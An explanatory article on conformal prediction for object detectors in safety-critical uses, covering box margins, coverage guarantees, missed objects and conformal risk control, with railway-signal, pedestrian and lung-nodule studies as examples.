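# Coverage guarantees and detector quality in safety-critical perception

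## What does a coverage guarantee on an object detector promise?

An object detector is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangle marking its position. Engineers use detectors to find pedestrians in front of cars, and are studying whether they can find signals along railway lines and runways ahead of landing aircraft. Nobody can tell from a network's inner workings when it will go wrong, so a developer who wants to use one where people could get hurt needs another way to say how often its output can be trusted.

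Conformal prediction is a statistical method for making such statements. It leaves the trained model unchanged, measures the model's errors on labelled examples kept out of training, and enlarges the model's outputs until they contain the truth at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. For a detector, it adds a margin around each rectangle. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the corrected output contains the truth, and the *base detector* is the detector whose outputs the method corrects.

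An *uncertainty wrapper*, which Kläs and Sembach described in a 2019 paper, is a separate model built around a perception model. At run time, it estimates an upper bound on the probability that the perception model's current output is wrong. It doesn't change the rectangle but adds this bound to it, and the bound can differ from one image to the next.

### What a detector outputs and how engineers score it

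The rectangle is a *bounding box*, four numbers that give the positions of its left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, describe the scores that usually come with it. An objectness score between 0 and 1 indicates how strongly the network's output supports the presence of any object in the box, and a list of class scores gives the relative support for each class, such as pedestrian, bicycle or car. The *confidence score* is the objectness score multiplied by the class score. It is often too high or too low to be read as a probability, and it has no statistical guarantee.

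A network can output thousands of boxes for one image, many of them on the same object. When two boxes overlap too much, a step called non-maximum suppression deletes the one with the lower confidence score. A second step discards every box whose score is below a *confidence threshold*. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some correct boxes.

The usual measure of overlap is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. A predicted box counts as a true positive if its IoU with a real object passes a set level, often 0.5, and its class is right. Any other predicted box is a false positive. A real object left without a matching box is a false negative, or *missed object*. Two ratios follow:

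- *Precision* is the share of predicted boxes that are true positives.
- *Recall* is the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Both depend on the confidence threshold, so engineers compare detectors by *average precision*, which summarises performance across all thresholds. Suppose there are four real objects and the detector outputs five boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After the first two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four boxes, both are 0.75, and the detector never finds the remaining object. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, after smoothing that gives each recall level the best precision available at that level or higher. Here it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The mean over all classes is the *mean average precision* (mAP) given in benchmark tables.

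A detector can score well on these measures even if its boxes cut off parts of objects. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a predicted box inside it that is equally tall but 36 pixels wide has an IoU of 0.9. That is excellent by the usual standard, but the box cuts off a strip of the pedestrian. The landing system that Zouzou and colleagues study crops the image to the predicted box and then looks for the four corners of the runway. Its estimate of the aircraft's position becomes unreliable with fewer than three corners in view. For a use like this, containment matters more than overlap, and conformal prediction usually targets containment.

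### A margin for one edge

For the left edge alone, an engineer wants the corrected edge to lie at or beyond the true one in at least 90% of cases. The share of failures the engineer accepts, here 10%, is the *error level* α, so the target coverage is 1 − α. The procedure is *split conformal prediction*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace it to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

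1. Set aside labelled images that play no part in training the detector. They form the *calibration set*.
2. Run the detector on these images and pair its boxes with the real objects, usually by IoU. A predicted box with a partner is a *matched box*. Let n be the number of matched boxes.
3. For each matched box, subtract the true position of the left edge from the predicted position. A positive error means that the object sticks out of the box by that many pixels, and a negative one means that the box had room to spare.
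4. Sort the n errors and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the margin. The brackets stand for rounding up.
5. At run time, move every predicted left edge outward by the margin.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1 the formula gives 100 × 0.9, so the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 6 pixels, every left edge moves 6 pixels to the left from then on. (If the detector habitually draws its boxes too large, the 90th error can be negative, and the "margin" then trims the box.)

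The theorem behind the recipe is

P(Y_new ∈ C(X_new)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X_new is a new image, Y_new is the truth about it and C(X_new) is the corrected output. It rests on one assumption about the data, *exchangeability*. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution as the original, so that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this. So do draws without replacement from a finite pool, although those draws are not independent, because each one changes what remains. For a detector the assumption means that someone could shuffle the calibration cases together with the case met in operation without changing their joint distribution, which a change of season or camera can easily upset.

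*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a proof that fits on a page. If we sort the error on the new case together with the 99 calibration errors, then under exchangeability the new error is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. The corrected edge reaches the true edge exactly when the new error is no larger than the margin, which means that it lands in one of the first 90 places. The probability of this is 90/100. In general, a new score falls at or below the b-th smallest of n calibration scores with probability b/(n + 1), a step that also appears in the proofs of *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023).

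This argument depends only on the order of the errors, not on their size. The new error is equally likely to have any rank, whether the detector is good, bad or guessing at random.

The rank argument also explains why the formula uses n + 1 rather than n. With 100 calibration errors, choosing the 90th smallest would give coverage of 90/101, a little under 90%. The formula gives the 91st, for coverage of 91/101. When no two errors are equal, coverage also cannot exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so with a large calibration set it is just above the target. Ties, which would occur if errors were rounded to whole pixels, can only raise coverage.

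With very few calibration cases, the rank given by the formula exceeds the number of errors. For n = 8 and α = 0.1, the margin would have to be the ninth smallest of eight errors. It is therefore infinite, and the box extends to the border of the image, which makes the output useless even though the theorem still holds.

The engineer has to finish training the detector before using the calibration data. A network that had trained on those images would make smaller errors on them than on new ones, so the error on a new image would tend to rank high among the calibration errors, and the margin would be too small. The training data can come from a different setting. A developer can take a detector that somebody else trained on street scenes and calibrate it on railway images, and the guarantee then applies to railway images.

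### Four edges at once

A box contains the whole object only if all four edges lie far enough out. De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*, applied split conformal prediction to bounding boxes, using pedestrian detection as their test case. They apply the method to each edge separately and define the error so that a positive value means the object extends past that edge.

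Running the procedure at error level α/4 for each of the four edges keeps the probability of a faulty box at or below α. This works because the probability that at least one edge fails is never more than the sum of the four separate probabilities, however the failures depend on one another. The method is called the Bonferroni correction. Without it, running each edge at α = 0.1 would let each fail in 10% of cases, and if the failures fell on different objects, 40% of the boxes would have a failed edge.

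Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, set the margin for each edge at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/4)⌉-th smallest of that edge's errors. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.975 = 97.5, rounded up to 98. The margin for one edge on its own was the tenth-largest error in the calibration set, but with four edges it is the second-largest, so two badly drawn boxes can determine how far an edge moves. A finite margin at 90% requires at least nine matched boxes for one edge and at least 39 for four.

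The correction is conservative because adding the four failure rates counts a box more than once if it fails on several edges. In the example, each edge fails in 2% of cases. If no box fails on more than one edge, 8% of boxes are faulty and coverage is 92%. If every faulty box fails on all four edges, only 2% are faulty and coverage is 98%. Real detectors fall between these two cases, since a box that is too small tends to be too small on several sides.

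*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) tries to avoid this by recording only the largest of the four errors for each matched box. The ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of those numbers becomes the margin for every side. With 99 boxes that is the 90th again, and because each box is counted only once, coverage of the whole box is 90%. The paper tested this on railway signals with a 90% target, using DiffusionDet, a detector that refines random boxes into object positions. Four separate margins in pixels covered 96% of matched objects, and the single margin covered 92%. The single margin also produced smaller corrected boxes, reducing the square root of the area ratio between corrected and original box from 1.88 to 1.53. However, a detector that errs mostly at the top edge then gets the same large margin at the bottom. *Adaptive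 Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing the ranks of the errors on the different edges instead of their sizes in pixels.

Engineers also have to choose the margin's unit, though the guarantee is the same with either choice. An additive margin is a fixed number of pixels, while a multiplicative margin is a fraction of the predicted width or height and so adds more pixels to large boxes than to small ones. De Grancey and colleagues preferred pixels for pedestrians, because a person close to the car already has a large box and a proportional margin would make it too large to use.

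The first of the two railway studies shows how much the margin can raise coverage. Andéol and colleagues took 1,395 frames from videos of 25 French railway lines and used 700 of them to calibrate DiffusionDet, which they had not trained further on railway images. Before correction, the predicted box contained the whole signal in only 10.6% of the cases where the detector had found one. With additive margins, the figure on the test images was 92.1%, against a target of 90%.

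### Two detectors with the same guarantee

The proof works for any detector, so coverage does not show whether a detector is good. Suppose an engineer calibrates two detectors on the same 99 pedestrians at α = 0.1. The first places its edges within a few pixels of the truth, while the second often cuts off an arm or a leg. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity each detector's margin is the same on all four sides.

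| | Precise detector | Crude detector |
|---|---|---|
| 90th smallest error, left edge | 2 pixels | 20 pixels |
| Coverage of the left edge with that margin | 90% | 90% |
| 98th smallest error, each of four edges | 4 pixels | 30 pixels |
| Guaranteed coverage of the whole box | at least 90% | at least 90% |
| A predicted box of 40 × 100 pixels becomes | 48 × 108 pixels | 100 × 160 pixels |
| Growth in area | 1.3 times | 4 times |

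Both detectors have a valid guarantee at the same coverage level. A car that steers around the first detector's boxes will leave pedestrians a little extra room, but a car that steers around the second detector's boxes may find no free path down an ordinary street.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also say that an accurate model leads to small prediction sets and a poor one to large, possibly infinite, sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of a score that is pure noise. The method then returns a random selection of possible answers, large enough to include the right one at the promised rate.

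But the width of the margin depends on both the detector and how the engineer defines the error, as the comparison between four margins and one showed. A poor definition can make a good detector look worse than it is. A fair comparison of two detectors by their margins must use the same definition of error and the same rule for pairing boxes with objects.

### What the promise averages over

"At least 90%" describes an average, which can be taken over objects or over images. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. Under an *object-level* guarantee, at least 90% of real objects lie inside their corrected boxes. Under an *image-level* guarantee, all the objects in an image, or some share of them fixed in advance, lie inside their corrected boxes in at least 90% of images.

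Object-level and image-level coverage can differ widely. Suppose that 100 street scenes contain five pedestrians each, and that the corrected boxes fail to fully enclose 50 of the 500 pedestrians. Object-level coverage is 90%. If the failures are concentrated in ten scenes, image-level coverage is also 90%. If they are spread out with one failure per scene, half of the scenes contain a failure and image-level coverage is 50%. Image-level coverage is more relevant for a vehicle that has to avoid everybody in the scene. The two are equal when every image contains exactly one object, as in a simple runway task.

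To get an image-level guarantee, the engineer computes one score per image, such as the smallest margin that would bring every object in the image inside a box, and ranks the images by score instead of ranking boxes as in the object-level method. The n in the formula is then the number of images. De Grancey and colleagues used a less strict score, the smallest margin that covers three-quarters of the objects in the image, which Andéol and colleagues later tested on the railway data.

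The object-level and image-level versions also make different assumptions. Andéol and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the object-level version implicitly treats objects in the same image as independent. That is doubtful for five pedestrians on the same dark street in the same rain. The image-level version assumes less, because it needs only the images to be independent and allows any dependence within an image.

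The procedure described above, with one margin per edge, belongs to the object-level family, but its errors come only from matched boxes. Its 90% is therefore a share of the objects that the detector found, not of all objects.

The 90% guarantee applies to the average over all images and objects, not to each image or kind of object separately. A detector can meet this target while covering nearly every nearby pedestrian but far fewer than 90% of distant ones. Timans and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data. They do guarantee an average for each class of object by calibrating the classes separately, so the 90% holds for cars and for bicycles individually. This requires enough calibration examples of each class.

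The probability in the theorem is averaged over calibration sets as well as new cases. If many teams each drew a fresh calibration set, computed the margin and checked it on one new case, at least 90% of their checks would succeed. A real project draws one calibration set and keeps the resulting margin. The long-run coverage of that margin may be somewhat above or below 90%, and it varies less from set to set as the calibration set grows.

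A single test result slightly below target is not evidence against the theorem. The first railway study measured 89.4% coverage with multiplicative margins, against a target of 90%. Andéol and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on average over repetitions, so coverage on one dataset need not match the target exactly.

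## What happens to the objects the detector misses?

Margins calibrated on matched boxes guarantee coverage only for objects the detector has found. A missed object has no predicted box, so it adds nothing to the calibration set and there is nothing to enlarge at run time. The first railway study, whose coverage figures appear above, made this point about its own results.

### The railway signal study

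Trains on high-speed lines show signals inside the cab. Equipping the whole French network this way would cost too much, so drivers on secondary lines still read trackside signals. Andéol and colleagues wanted a detector that could assist these drivers. No standard benchmark existed, so they built a dataset from 25 videos of about an hour and a half each, filmed from the driver's viewpoint. They ran an existing detector over the footage with a low confidence threshold and kept frames in which it detected something, at least three seconds apart. They then discarded its boxes and marked every visible signal by hand. The 1,395 images contain 2,382 signals.

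Choosing frames this way probably makes signals in the dataset easier to detect than signals on the railway. If the existing detector missed a signal even at a low threshold, that signal entered the dataset only when something else in the same frame triggered a detection. Recall measured on these images is therefore probably somewhat too high. The paper also describes its range of light conditions as far from exhaustive.

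The team compared four detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and counted only boxes with the COCO label "traffic light". On 300 validation images, they measured the following average precision, first with a lenient IoU threshold for a correct box and then with a strict one.

| Detector | IoU of at least 0.3 | IoU of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s (small version) | 0.239 | 0.033 |
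| YOLOv5x (large version) | 0.287 | 0.093 |
| DETR | 0.531 | 0.008 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.839 | 0.325 |

A detector's average precision cannot exceed its highest recall across confidence thresholds, because precision is never above 1. DiffusionDet can therefore find at least 84% of the validation signals if the user accepts enough false alarms. For YOLOv5s, this lower bound is only 24%.

The team chose DiffusionDet and kept 395 images for the test. Before correction, only 10.6% of detected signals lay entirely inside their boxes, which is not surprising even for a good detector. Training rewards a close fit, so a box edge is likely to fall too far in about as often as too far out. If each edge were far enough out half the time, independently of the others, all four would be far enough out in one case in 16, or about 6%.

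The margins that raised this share to 92.1% were only 4.7 pixels on the left, 7.2 at the top, 6.9 on the right and 5.7 at the bottom. But signals are small in these images, and Andéol and colleagues found that the corrected boxes had on average 2.86 times the area of the originals, a ratio they call the *stretch*. These margins multiply the area of a 12 × 30 pixel box by 2.8, but that of a 60 × 150 pixel box by only 1.3.

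With proportional margins, every box grows by the same factor. Calibration set the margins at 22% of the predicted width on the left and 21% on the right, and 37% of the predicted height at the top and 21% at the bottom. Each box's area therefore becomes 1.43 × 1.58 = 2.26 times as large.

The study's coverage figures leave out the signals that DiffusionDet missed. If a detector misses many signals, it correctly boxes only a small number of them, even when most of the boxes it produces are correct. Andéol and colleagues conclude that "a conformalized predictor is only as good as its base predictor". They consider the correction useful for certification and recommend it as a complement to careful training and fine-tuning.

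The conclusion rests on reasoning rather than a comparison, because the study calibrated only one detector. The study also does not report DiffusionDet's recall at the confidence threshold used in the test, so readers cannot calculate what share of all signals ended up inside a corrected box. If recall were 0.84, for example, the share would be about 77%.

### From detected objects to all objects

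That last figure comes from multiplying two rates. A corrected box encloses an object only if the detector finds the object and the margin is then large enough. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(enclosed) = P(found) × P(enclosed | found).

The first factor is recall and the second is coverage among detected objects, which is the quantity that box-level calibration controls. The formula counts every missed object as a failure. (A box meant for a neighbour might happen to enclose it, but no system should rely on that.)

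With 0.9 coverage of detected objects, a detector with recall 0.6 encloses 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of all objects, and one with recall 0.95 encloses 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Out of 1,000 signals along a line, the first detector would enclose about 540 and the second about 855.

| | Recall 0.6 | Recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Found and fully enclosed | 540 | 855 |
| Found but partly cut off | 60 | 95 |
| Missed | 400 | 50 |

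Both detectors have the same 90% guarantee and would pass a test of it. The weaker one even leaves fewer signals partly cut off, because it draws fewer boxes around real signals.

The table also shows that a stricter error level, which widens the margins, is most useful when the detector already finds nearly every signal. Halving α to 5% would enclose about 47 more signals for the detector with recall 0.95 and remove a third of its failures. For the detector with recall 0.6, it would enclose 30 more and leave 430 failures.

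Recall also limits the share of all objects that the boxes can enclose. With recall of 0.6, the boxes would enclose only 60% of objects even if no box cut off any part of a detected object. To enclose 90% of all objects, an engineer needs recall of at least 0.9. At recall 0.95, coverage among detected objects has to be 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, so the engineer would set α near 5% and accept larger boxes.

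Developers can be more certain of coverage among detected objects, which a theorem guarantees, than of recall, which is an ordinary test result that depends on the chosen confidence threshold. They can calibrate that threshold too, as Andéol and colleagues do in their 2025 paper. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also lets in low-scoring boxes, which tend to fit less well, so the margins may be wider after recalibration.

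A similar calculation applies to the boxes on a screen, with precision in place of recall. If precision is 0.8 and coverage is 0.9, then 72% of the corrected boxes enclose a whole object. Another 8% cut off part of an object, and the remaining 20% have no matching object. The 90% is therefore not the chance that any given corrected box contains an object.

### How the pairing rule selects the errors

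Whether an object counts as found depends on the pairing rule as well as the detector. In the first railway study, the rule pairs each real signal in turn with the most confident unassigned predicted box whose IoU with the signal exceeds a set level. Timans and colleagues discard boxes with a confidence score below 0.5, then use the Hungarian algorithm, which looks for the best pairing across the whole image, with a minimum IoU of 0.5. Cyusa Mukama, Messoudi and colleagues (2024), in *Copula-based conformal prediction for object detection*, also require both a minimum overlap and a minimum score.

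The minimum IoU limits how large a recorded error can be. Suppose a real object is w pixels wide and the left edge of its predicted box lies e pixels too far in. A strip of width e is then outside the box, so the two boxes share at most a fraction (w − e)/w of the object's area. The area they cover together is at least the object's whole area, so the IoU is at most (w − e)/w. A rule that demands an IoU of at least τ therefore admits only errors with

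e ≤ (1 − τ) × w.

For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, the largest possible error is 28 pixels at τ = 0.3, 20 at τ = 0.5 and 8 at τ = 0.8. A box with a larger error doesn't enter the calibration set and instead counts as a missed object and a false alarm in the evaluation.

An invented example shows the effect on the margin. A detector draws a box near each of 99 pedestrians, who are all 40 pixels wide. The boxes are correct on three sides, but the left edge is too far in by varying amounts. An engineer calibrates the left edge at α = 0.1 under three pairing rules.

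| Minimum IoU | Matched boxes | Rank of the error used | Margin | Left edge reached, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | 90th | 22 pixels | 90 |
| 0.5 | 89 | 81st | 12 pixels | 81 |
| 0.8 | 59 | 54th | 6 pixels | 54 |

Each row uses the same detector, boxes and stated guarantee of 90%. The strictest rule gives by far the smallest margin, but the corrected boxes then reach the left edge of only 54 pedestrians instead of 90. Failures excluded from the coverage figure lower recall instead, so a report that gives coverage and margins without recall at the same IoU level omits them.

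The average precision figures from the railway study suggest that this can matter a great deal with real detectors. DETR's average precision falls from 0.531 at the lenient IoU level to 0.008 at the strict one, so it finds many signals but places few boxes precisely. Calibrating it at an IoU of 0.8 would probably use only a small minority of its boxes, and the margins would be narrow. For this reason, Andéol and colleagues treat the pairing as part of the conformal procedure in their second railway study. The first study does not report its pairing level, so its margins are hard to compare with those of other papers.

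The pairing also needs the true boxes, which nobody has at run time, so neither the system nor its user can identify which boxes the guarantee covers. The detector still outputs badly placed boxes like those a strict rule excluded from calibration, and the system adds the same narrow margin to them.

In a crowd, a very lenient matching rule can pair a pedestrian the detector missed with the box of the person standing next to them. The recorded error is then the distance between the two people, which widens the margin for everyone.

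*Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*, the pedestrian study whose method the railway team adopted, defines success as an object's predicted box containing its whole true box. This assumes that the object has a predicted box. The study's image-level version has a target of covering three-quarters of the pedestrians in an image, and it doesn't pair predictions with pedestrians because any enlarged box can cover any of them. Missed pedestrians still count, so if the detector finds only half of the people in a scene, the boxes around those people have to grow until they also cover some of the people it missed.

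The pedestrian study in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) compared guarantees for single edges, whole boxes and whole images, and found the edge and box guarantees better suited to locating pedestrians. Those two guarantees don't cover pedestrians the detector misses, which is partly why their boxes are small enough to use.

### Objects with the wrong label

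The pedestrian study and the first railway study each dealt with one class of object. On a street with cars, trucks and bicycles, a detector can also find an object but mislabel it. This matters if each class has its own margins, because a truck labelled as a car would get the margins for cars, which may be too small. Timans and colleagues designed their two-step method for this problem.

The first step replaces the single predicted label with a set of labels. For each calibration object in a class, the engineer records the probability the detector gave to the correct label. Ranking these values gives a cut-off for the class, just as ranking the edge errors gives a margin. At run time, the set contains every class whose probability reaches its cut-off. Timans and colleagues set the error level at 1%, so that the set contains the true label for at least 99% of the objects in each class.

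For each edge, the second step uses the largest margin of any class in the set. If the left-edge margin is 12 pixels for cars and 25 for trucks, and the set contains both, the left edge gets 25. The box step has its own error level of 10%. Timans and colleagues multiply the two steps' coverage rates, 0.99 × 0.90, to get a combined guarantee of about 89%.

They tested the method on COCO and two sets of driving images, Cityscapes and BDD100k, with detectors trained on COCO. For six classes, including people, bicycles and cars, the label sets and the boxes both reached their target coverage. The label sets contained four labels or fewer on average. Using only the detector's top label gave smaller boxes, but coverage of the true label stayed below target. Using all possible labels was safe but made the boxes much too wide. The two-step method tended to exceed its target, probably because it always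 takes the largest margin in the set.

The guarantee holds for an object that the detector mislabels, but not for one that it draws no box around. Timans and colleagues state this limit themselves.

Their results on BDD100k show how misleading coverage can be on its own. An object counts as covered here when every true edge of its box lies between an inner and an outer limit. With fixed-width margins and the Bonferroni correction, coverage was 99.9% for detected objects of up to 32 × 32 pixels and 76.6% for those larger than 96 × 96. The detector's average precision was 0.07 for the small objects, compared with 0.31 for the large ones. (This version of average precision averages over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95, so it penalises loose boxes as well as missing ones.) Small objects, which on a road include distant pedestrians, are the detector's weakest category, but a report that gave only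 coverage would make them look like its strongest.

Later work has mostly improved the margins around detected boxes, which does not recover objects the detector missed. Cyusa Mukama and colleagues model how errors on a box's four edges occur together, which allows smaller regions than the Bonferroni correction does. They list as a limitation that "the guarantees only apply to detected objects". Ries and colleagues adjust each box's margin using the detector's own uncertainty estimate. On three driving datasets, this raised the boxes' IoU by up to 19% without loss of coverage.

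Andéol and Masséna (2025), in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, note that conformal methods for detectors often deal only with subtasks, usually location and sometimes classification. Commercial software also uses this approach, as in MathWorks' *Quantify Uncertainty in Object Detection Using Split Conformal Prediction*, a worked example for predicted labels and boxes available since release R2026a.

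### When another component handles the misses

A guarantee for detected objects can still be what an engineer needs if another part of the system deals with missed objects. The first railway study is designed for such a use. It takes its chain of components from *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022), where one component locates the signal and a later one reads it. If the box cuts off a lamp, the later component may misread the signal. A margin that keeps the whole signal in view reduces that risk, whatever the detector's recall. Timans and colleagues suggest a similar use in robotics, where the inner limit of a box could mark a safe zone for a robot to grasp.

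A miss is easy to notice in some tasks. An aircraft approaching a known airport should have exactly one runway ahead, so an empty output is a warning, and the landing system can hand control back to the pilot. A railway camera system can make a similar check only if it also has the expected locations of signals. On a street, nobody knows in advance how many pedestrians there should be, so this check can't reveal a missed one.

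Where a miss is not obvious, engineers can add redundancy. Alecu and colleagues examine several remedies for the errors of machine-learning components, including a second model of a different design, run-time monitoring and the use of several frames in a row. A signal appears in many frames as a train approaches it. If a detector with recall 0.6 missed signals independently from frame to frame, it would miss the same one five times in a row in only 1% of cases. But a branch that hides a signal in one frame usually hides it in the next as well, so the real figure is likely to be much higher. Similarly, a second detector adds less protection if it fails in the same fog as the first. Alecu and colleagues found that machine-learning components performed far below what rail and automotive safety objectives required at the time.

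Another option is to design the system so that a miss leads to a safe action. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a machine-learning model that proposes a result, such as a free track ahead, and an independent controller that checks the proposal against rules on gauge, curvature and other geometry. Safety then depends only on the controller. If the model finds no free track, the controller has nothing to approve and the train can be made to stop. The same arrangement would not protect a train that keeps moving unless an obstacle is detected, because a missed obstacle gives the controller no proposal to reject.

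Human supervision has the same gap. Bocault (2024), writing for the International Railway Safety Council, discusses systems that inform an operator instead of acting directly, such as those that detect cracks in rails. If the algorithm wrongly outputs nothing, the operator has no chance to question the result and react. A driver watching the line can still see a signal that the detector missed, but a maintenance engineer who opens only the images flagged by the software will never see a missed crack.

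## Can the guarantee be extended to missed objects?

When a detector misses an object, the network's raw output often still contains a box for it, but with a score below the confidence threshold. A calibration set can determine how far to lower the threshold, much as it determines the size of a margin. Split conformal prediction is too coarse for this because it records each case as a success or a failure, while a detector can partly succeed on an image, for example by finding four of five pedestrians.

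### Conformal risk control

In 2022, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced *conformal risk control*, which extends the method to any bounded *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For missed objects, a natural loss is the share of an image's objects that have no matching box, so missing one of five pedestrians gives a loss of 0.2. An image without objects has a loss of 0.

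The method sets a single parameter λ, and larger values make the output more cautious. To calibrate a confidence threshold, the engineer can let λ be 1 minus the threshold, so that raising λ lets more boxes through. Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration image i, and B the largest value the loss can take. The engineer picks the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new image is then at most α, provided that four conditions hold:

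- The calibration images and the new image are exchangeable.
- The loss always lies between 0 and B.
- The loss never rises as λ grows.
- At the largest λ, the loss on every image is 0, or at least no more than α.

(The loss also has to be continuous from the right in λ, which it is if a box whose score exactly equals the threshold stays in.)

With 99 images, α = 0.1 and B = 1, the losses on the calibration images may add up to at most 9, an average of 9.1%. The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new image, which the engineer assumes has the maximum loss. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, the rule allows 9 failures in 99. This is the same as taking the 90th smallest error as the margin, so split conformal prediction is a special case of the rule.

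The rule works because its λ is at least as large as the one the engineer would choose if they could also label the new image. That ideal λ is the smallest at which the average loss over all n + 1 images is at most α. It does not depend on the order of the images, so under exchangeability the expected loss on the new image equals the expected average, which is at most α. The engineer does not know the loss on the new image and uses B in its place, which can only make λ larger. Since the loss never rises with λ, the expected loss stays at or below α. The last condition ensures that the ideal λ exists, and it is the hardest one for an object detector to satisfy.

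### A confidence threshold for lung scans

Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, used the method to calibrate an existing detector of lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. They did not change the detector, which had been trained on 601 CT scans. It covers each scan with a dense grid of overlapping boxes and scores each box. The team checked that every nodule had at least one box on it, so a threshold of 0 misses no nodules and the last condition holds.

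The loss was the share of a scan's nodules that the detector missed, and the target was 90% sensitivity (the medical term for recall). A nodule counted as found if a box scoring above the threshold overlapped it at all, because a radiologist would examine the exact outline anyway.

Four radiologists had labelled the scans, and they often disagreed. The full collection contains 2,669 lesions that at least one of them marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, but all four agreed on only 928 of these. Hulsman and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with different definitions of a real nodule. For each definition, they calibrated on half of the scans, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over 10,000 random splits. For comparison, they also ran the detector with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

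| A nodule is real if marked by | Sensitivity, threshold 0.5 | False alarms per scan | Sensitivity, calibrated | False alarms per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 radiologists | 90.34% | 1.70 | 91.35% | 2.25 |
| at least 2 radiologists | 83.35% | 2.06 | 90.65% | 14.24 |
| at least 1 radiologist | 71.29% | 1.66 | 90.74% | 118.35 |

All three calibrated thresholds meet the target. According to Hulsman and colleagues, AI systems in clinical use typically produce one to four false alarms per scan, so the first threshold is practical and the third is useless. The last row still includes the nodules that every radiologist marked, but the increase in false alarms comes from including those that only one or two marked. The detector's training data omitted these nodules, so it tends to give them low scores, and the threshold must be much lower to include them.

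In the first row, calibration changed little because a threshold of 0.5 happened to be about right for nodules like those in the training data. Sensitivity ended up above 90% partly because the calibration set had only 49 scans, so the losses could add up to at most 4, an average of 8.2% per scan. With more scans the correction shrinks, and Hulsman and colleagues note that the result then barely differs from choosing the threshold that finds 90% of the calibration nodules. Conformal risk control is otherwise ordinary tuning, but it adds a statement about future scans.

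The loss also gives every scan the same weight. Hulsman and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that finds nine of ten nodules in one scan and one of two in another. It finds 83% of all nodules, but its average sensitivity per scan is 70%. They prefer the per-scan average for patient safety, because the overall figure can be high despite poor results on a few difficult scans.

### Threshold first, then margins and labels

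A calibrated threshold does not ensure that the boxes above it contain whole objects or carry the right labels. The engineer still needs margins and label sets, and these depend on the threshold, because it determines which boxes there are to enlarge. In their 2025 paper, Andéol and colleagues introduced *sequential conformal risk control* to calibrate all three on the same images:

1. **Threshold.** Choose the confidence threshold so that the average confidence loss stays within a budget α_cnf. The paper's main losses count boxes. One of them gives an image a loss of 1 if it has fewer boxes than objects. The other is the shortfall as a share, so four boxes for five objects give a loss of 0.2.
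2. **Pairing.** Pair every real object with the nearest remaining box. "Nearest" can mean the box that needs the smallest margin to contain the object, the box that gives the highest probability to its true label, or a mixture of the two. Two objects may share a box.
3. **Margins.** Choose one margin for all boxes, in pixels or as a fraction of box size, so that the average location loss stays within α_loc. This loss can be the share of an image's objects that are not fully inside their paired boxes.
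4. **Labels.** Choose a probability cut-off for the label sets so that the average share of objects whose true label is absent stays within α_cls.

Unlike the IoU rules used for matched boxes, this pairing includes objects that the detector missed. Each missed object is paired with a box meant for something else and counts as a failure unless the margin is wide enough to reach it. If an image has objects but no predicted boxes, its loss is 1.

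The first step produces two thresholds. With 99 calibration images and a confidence budget of 0.1, the engineer finds the highest threshold at which the losses add up to at most 9, as in ordinary conformal risk control, and the highest at which they add up to at most 10. The second calculation leaves out the loss of 1 that the first assumes for the new image, so its threshold is at least as high. The ideal threshold, which would use the new image's actual loss, lies between the two.

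The engineer calibrates the margins and label sets with the higher threshold but runs the detector with the lower one. The higher threshold leaves fewer boxes, so the margins are at least as wide as the ideal threshold would require. At run time, the lower threshold leaves at least as many boxes as the ideal one would. Both differences err on the safe side. Using one threshold throughout would leave a gap in the proof, because the engineer fitted it to the calibration images and not to the new image, so margins calibrated with it might be slightly too narrow. Earlier two-stage methods either split the calibration data in two to avoid this problem or gave a guarantee that holds only in the limit of unlimited data.

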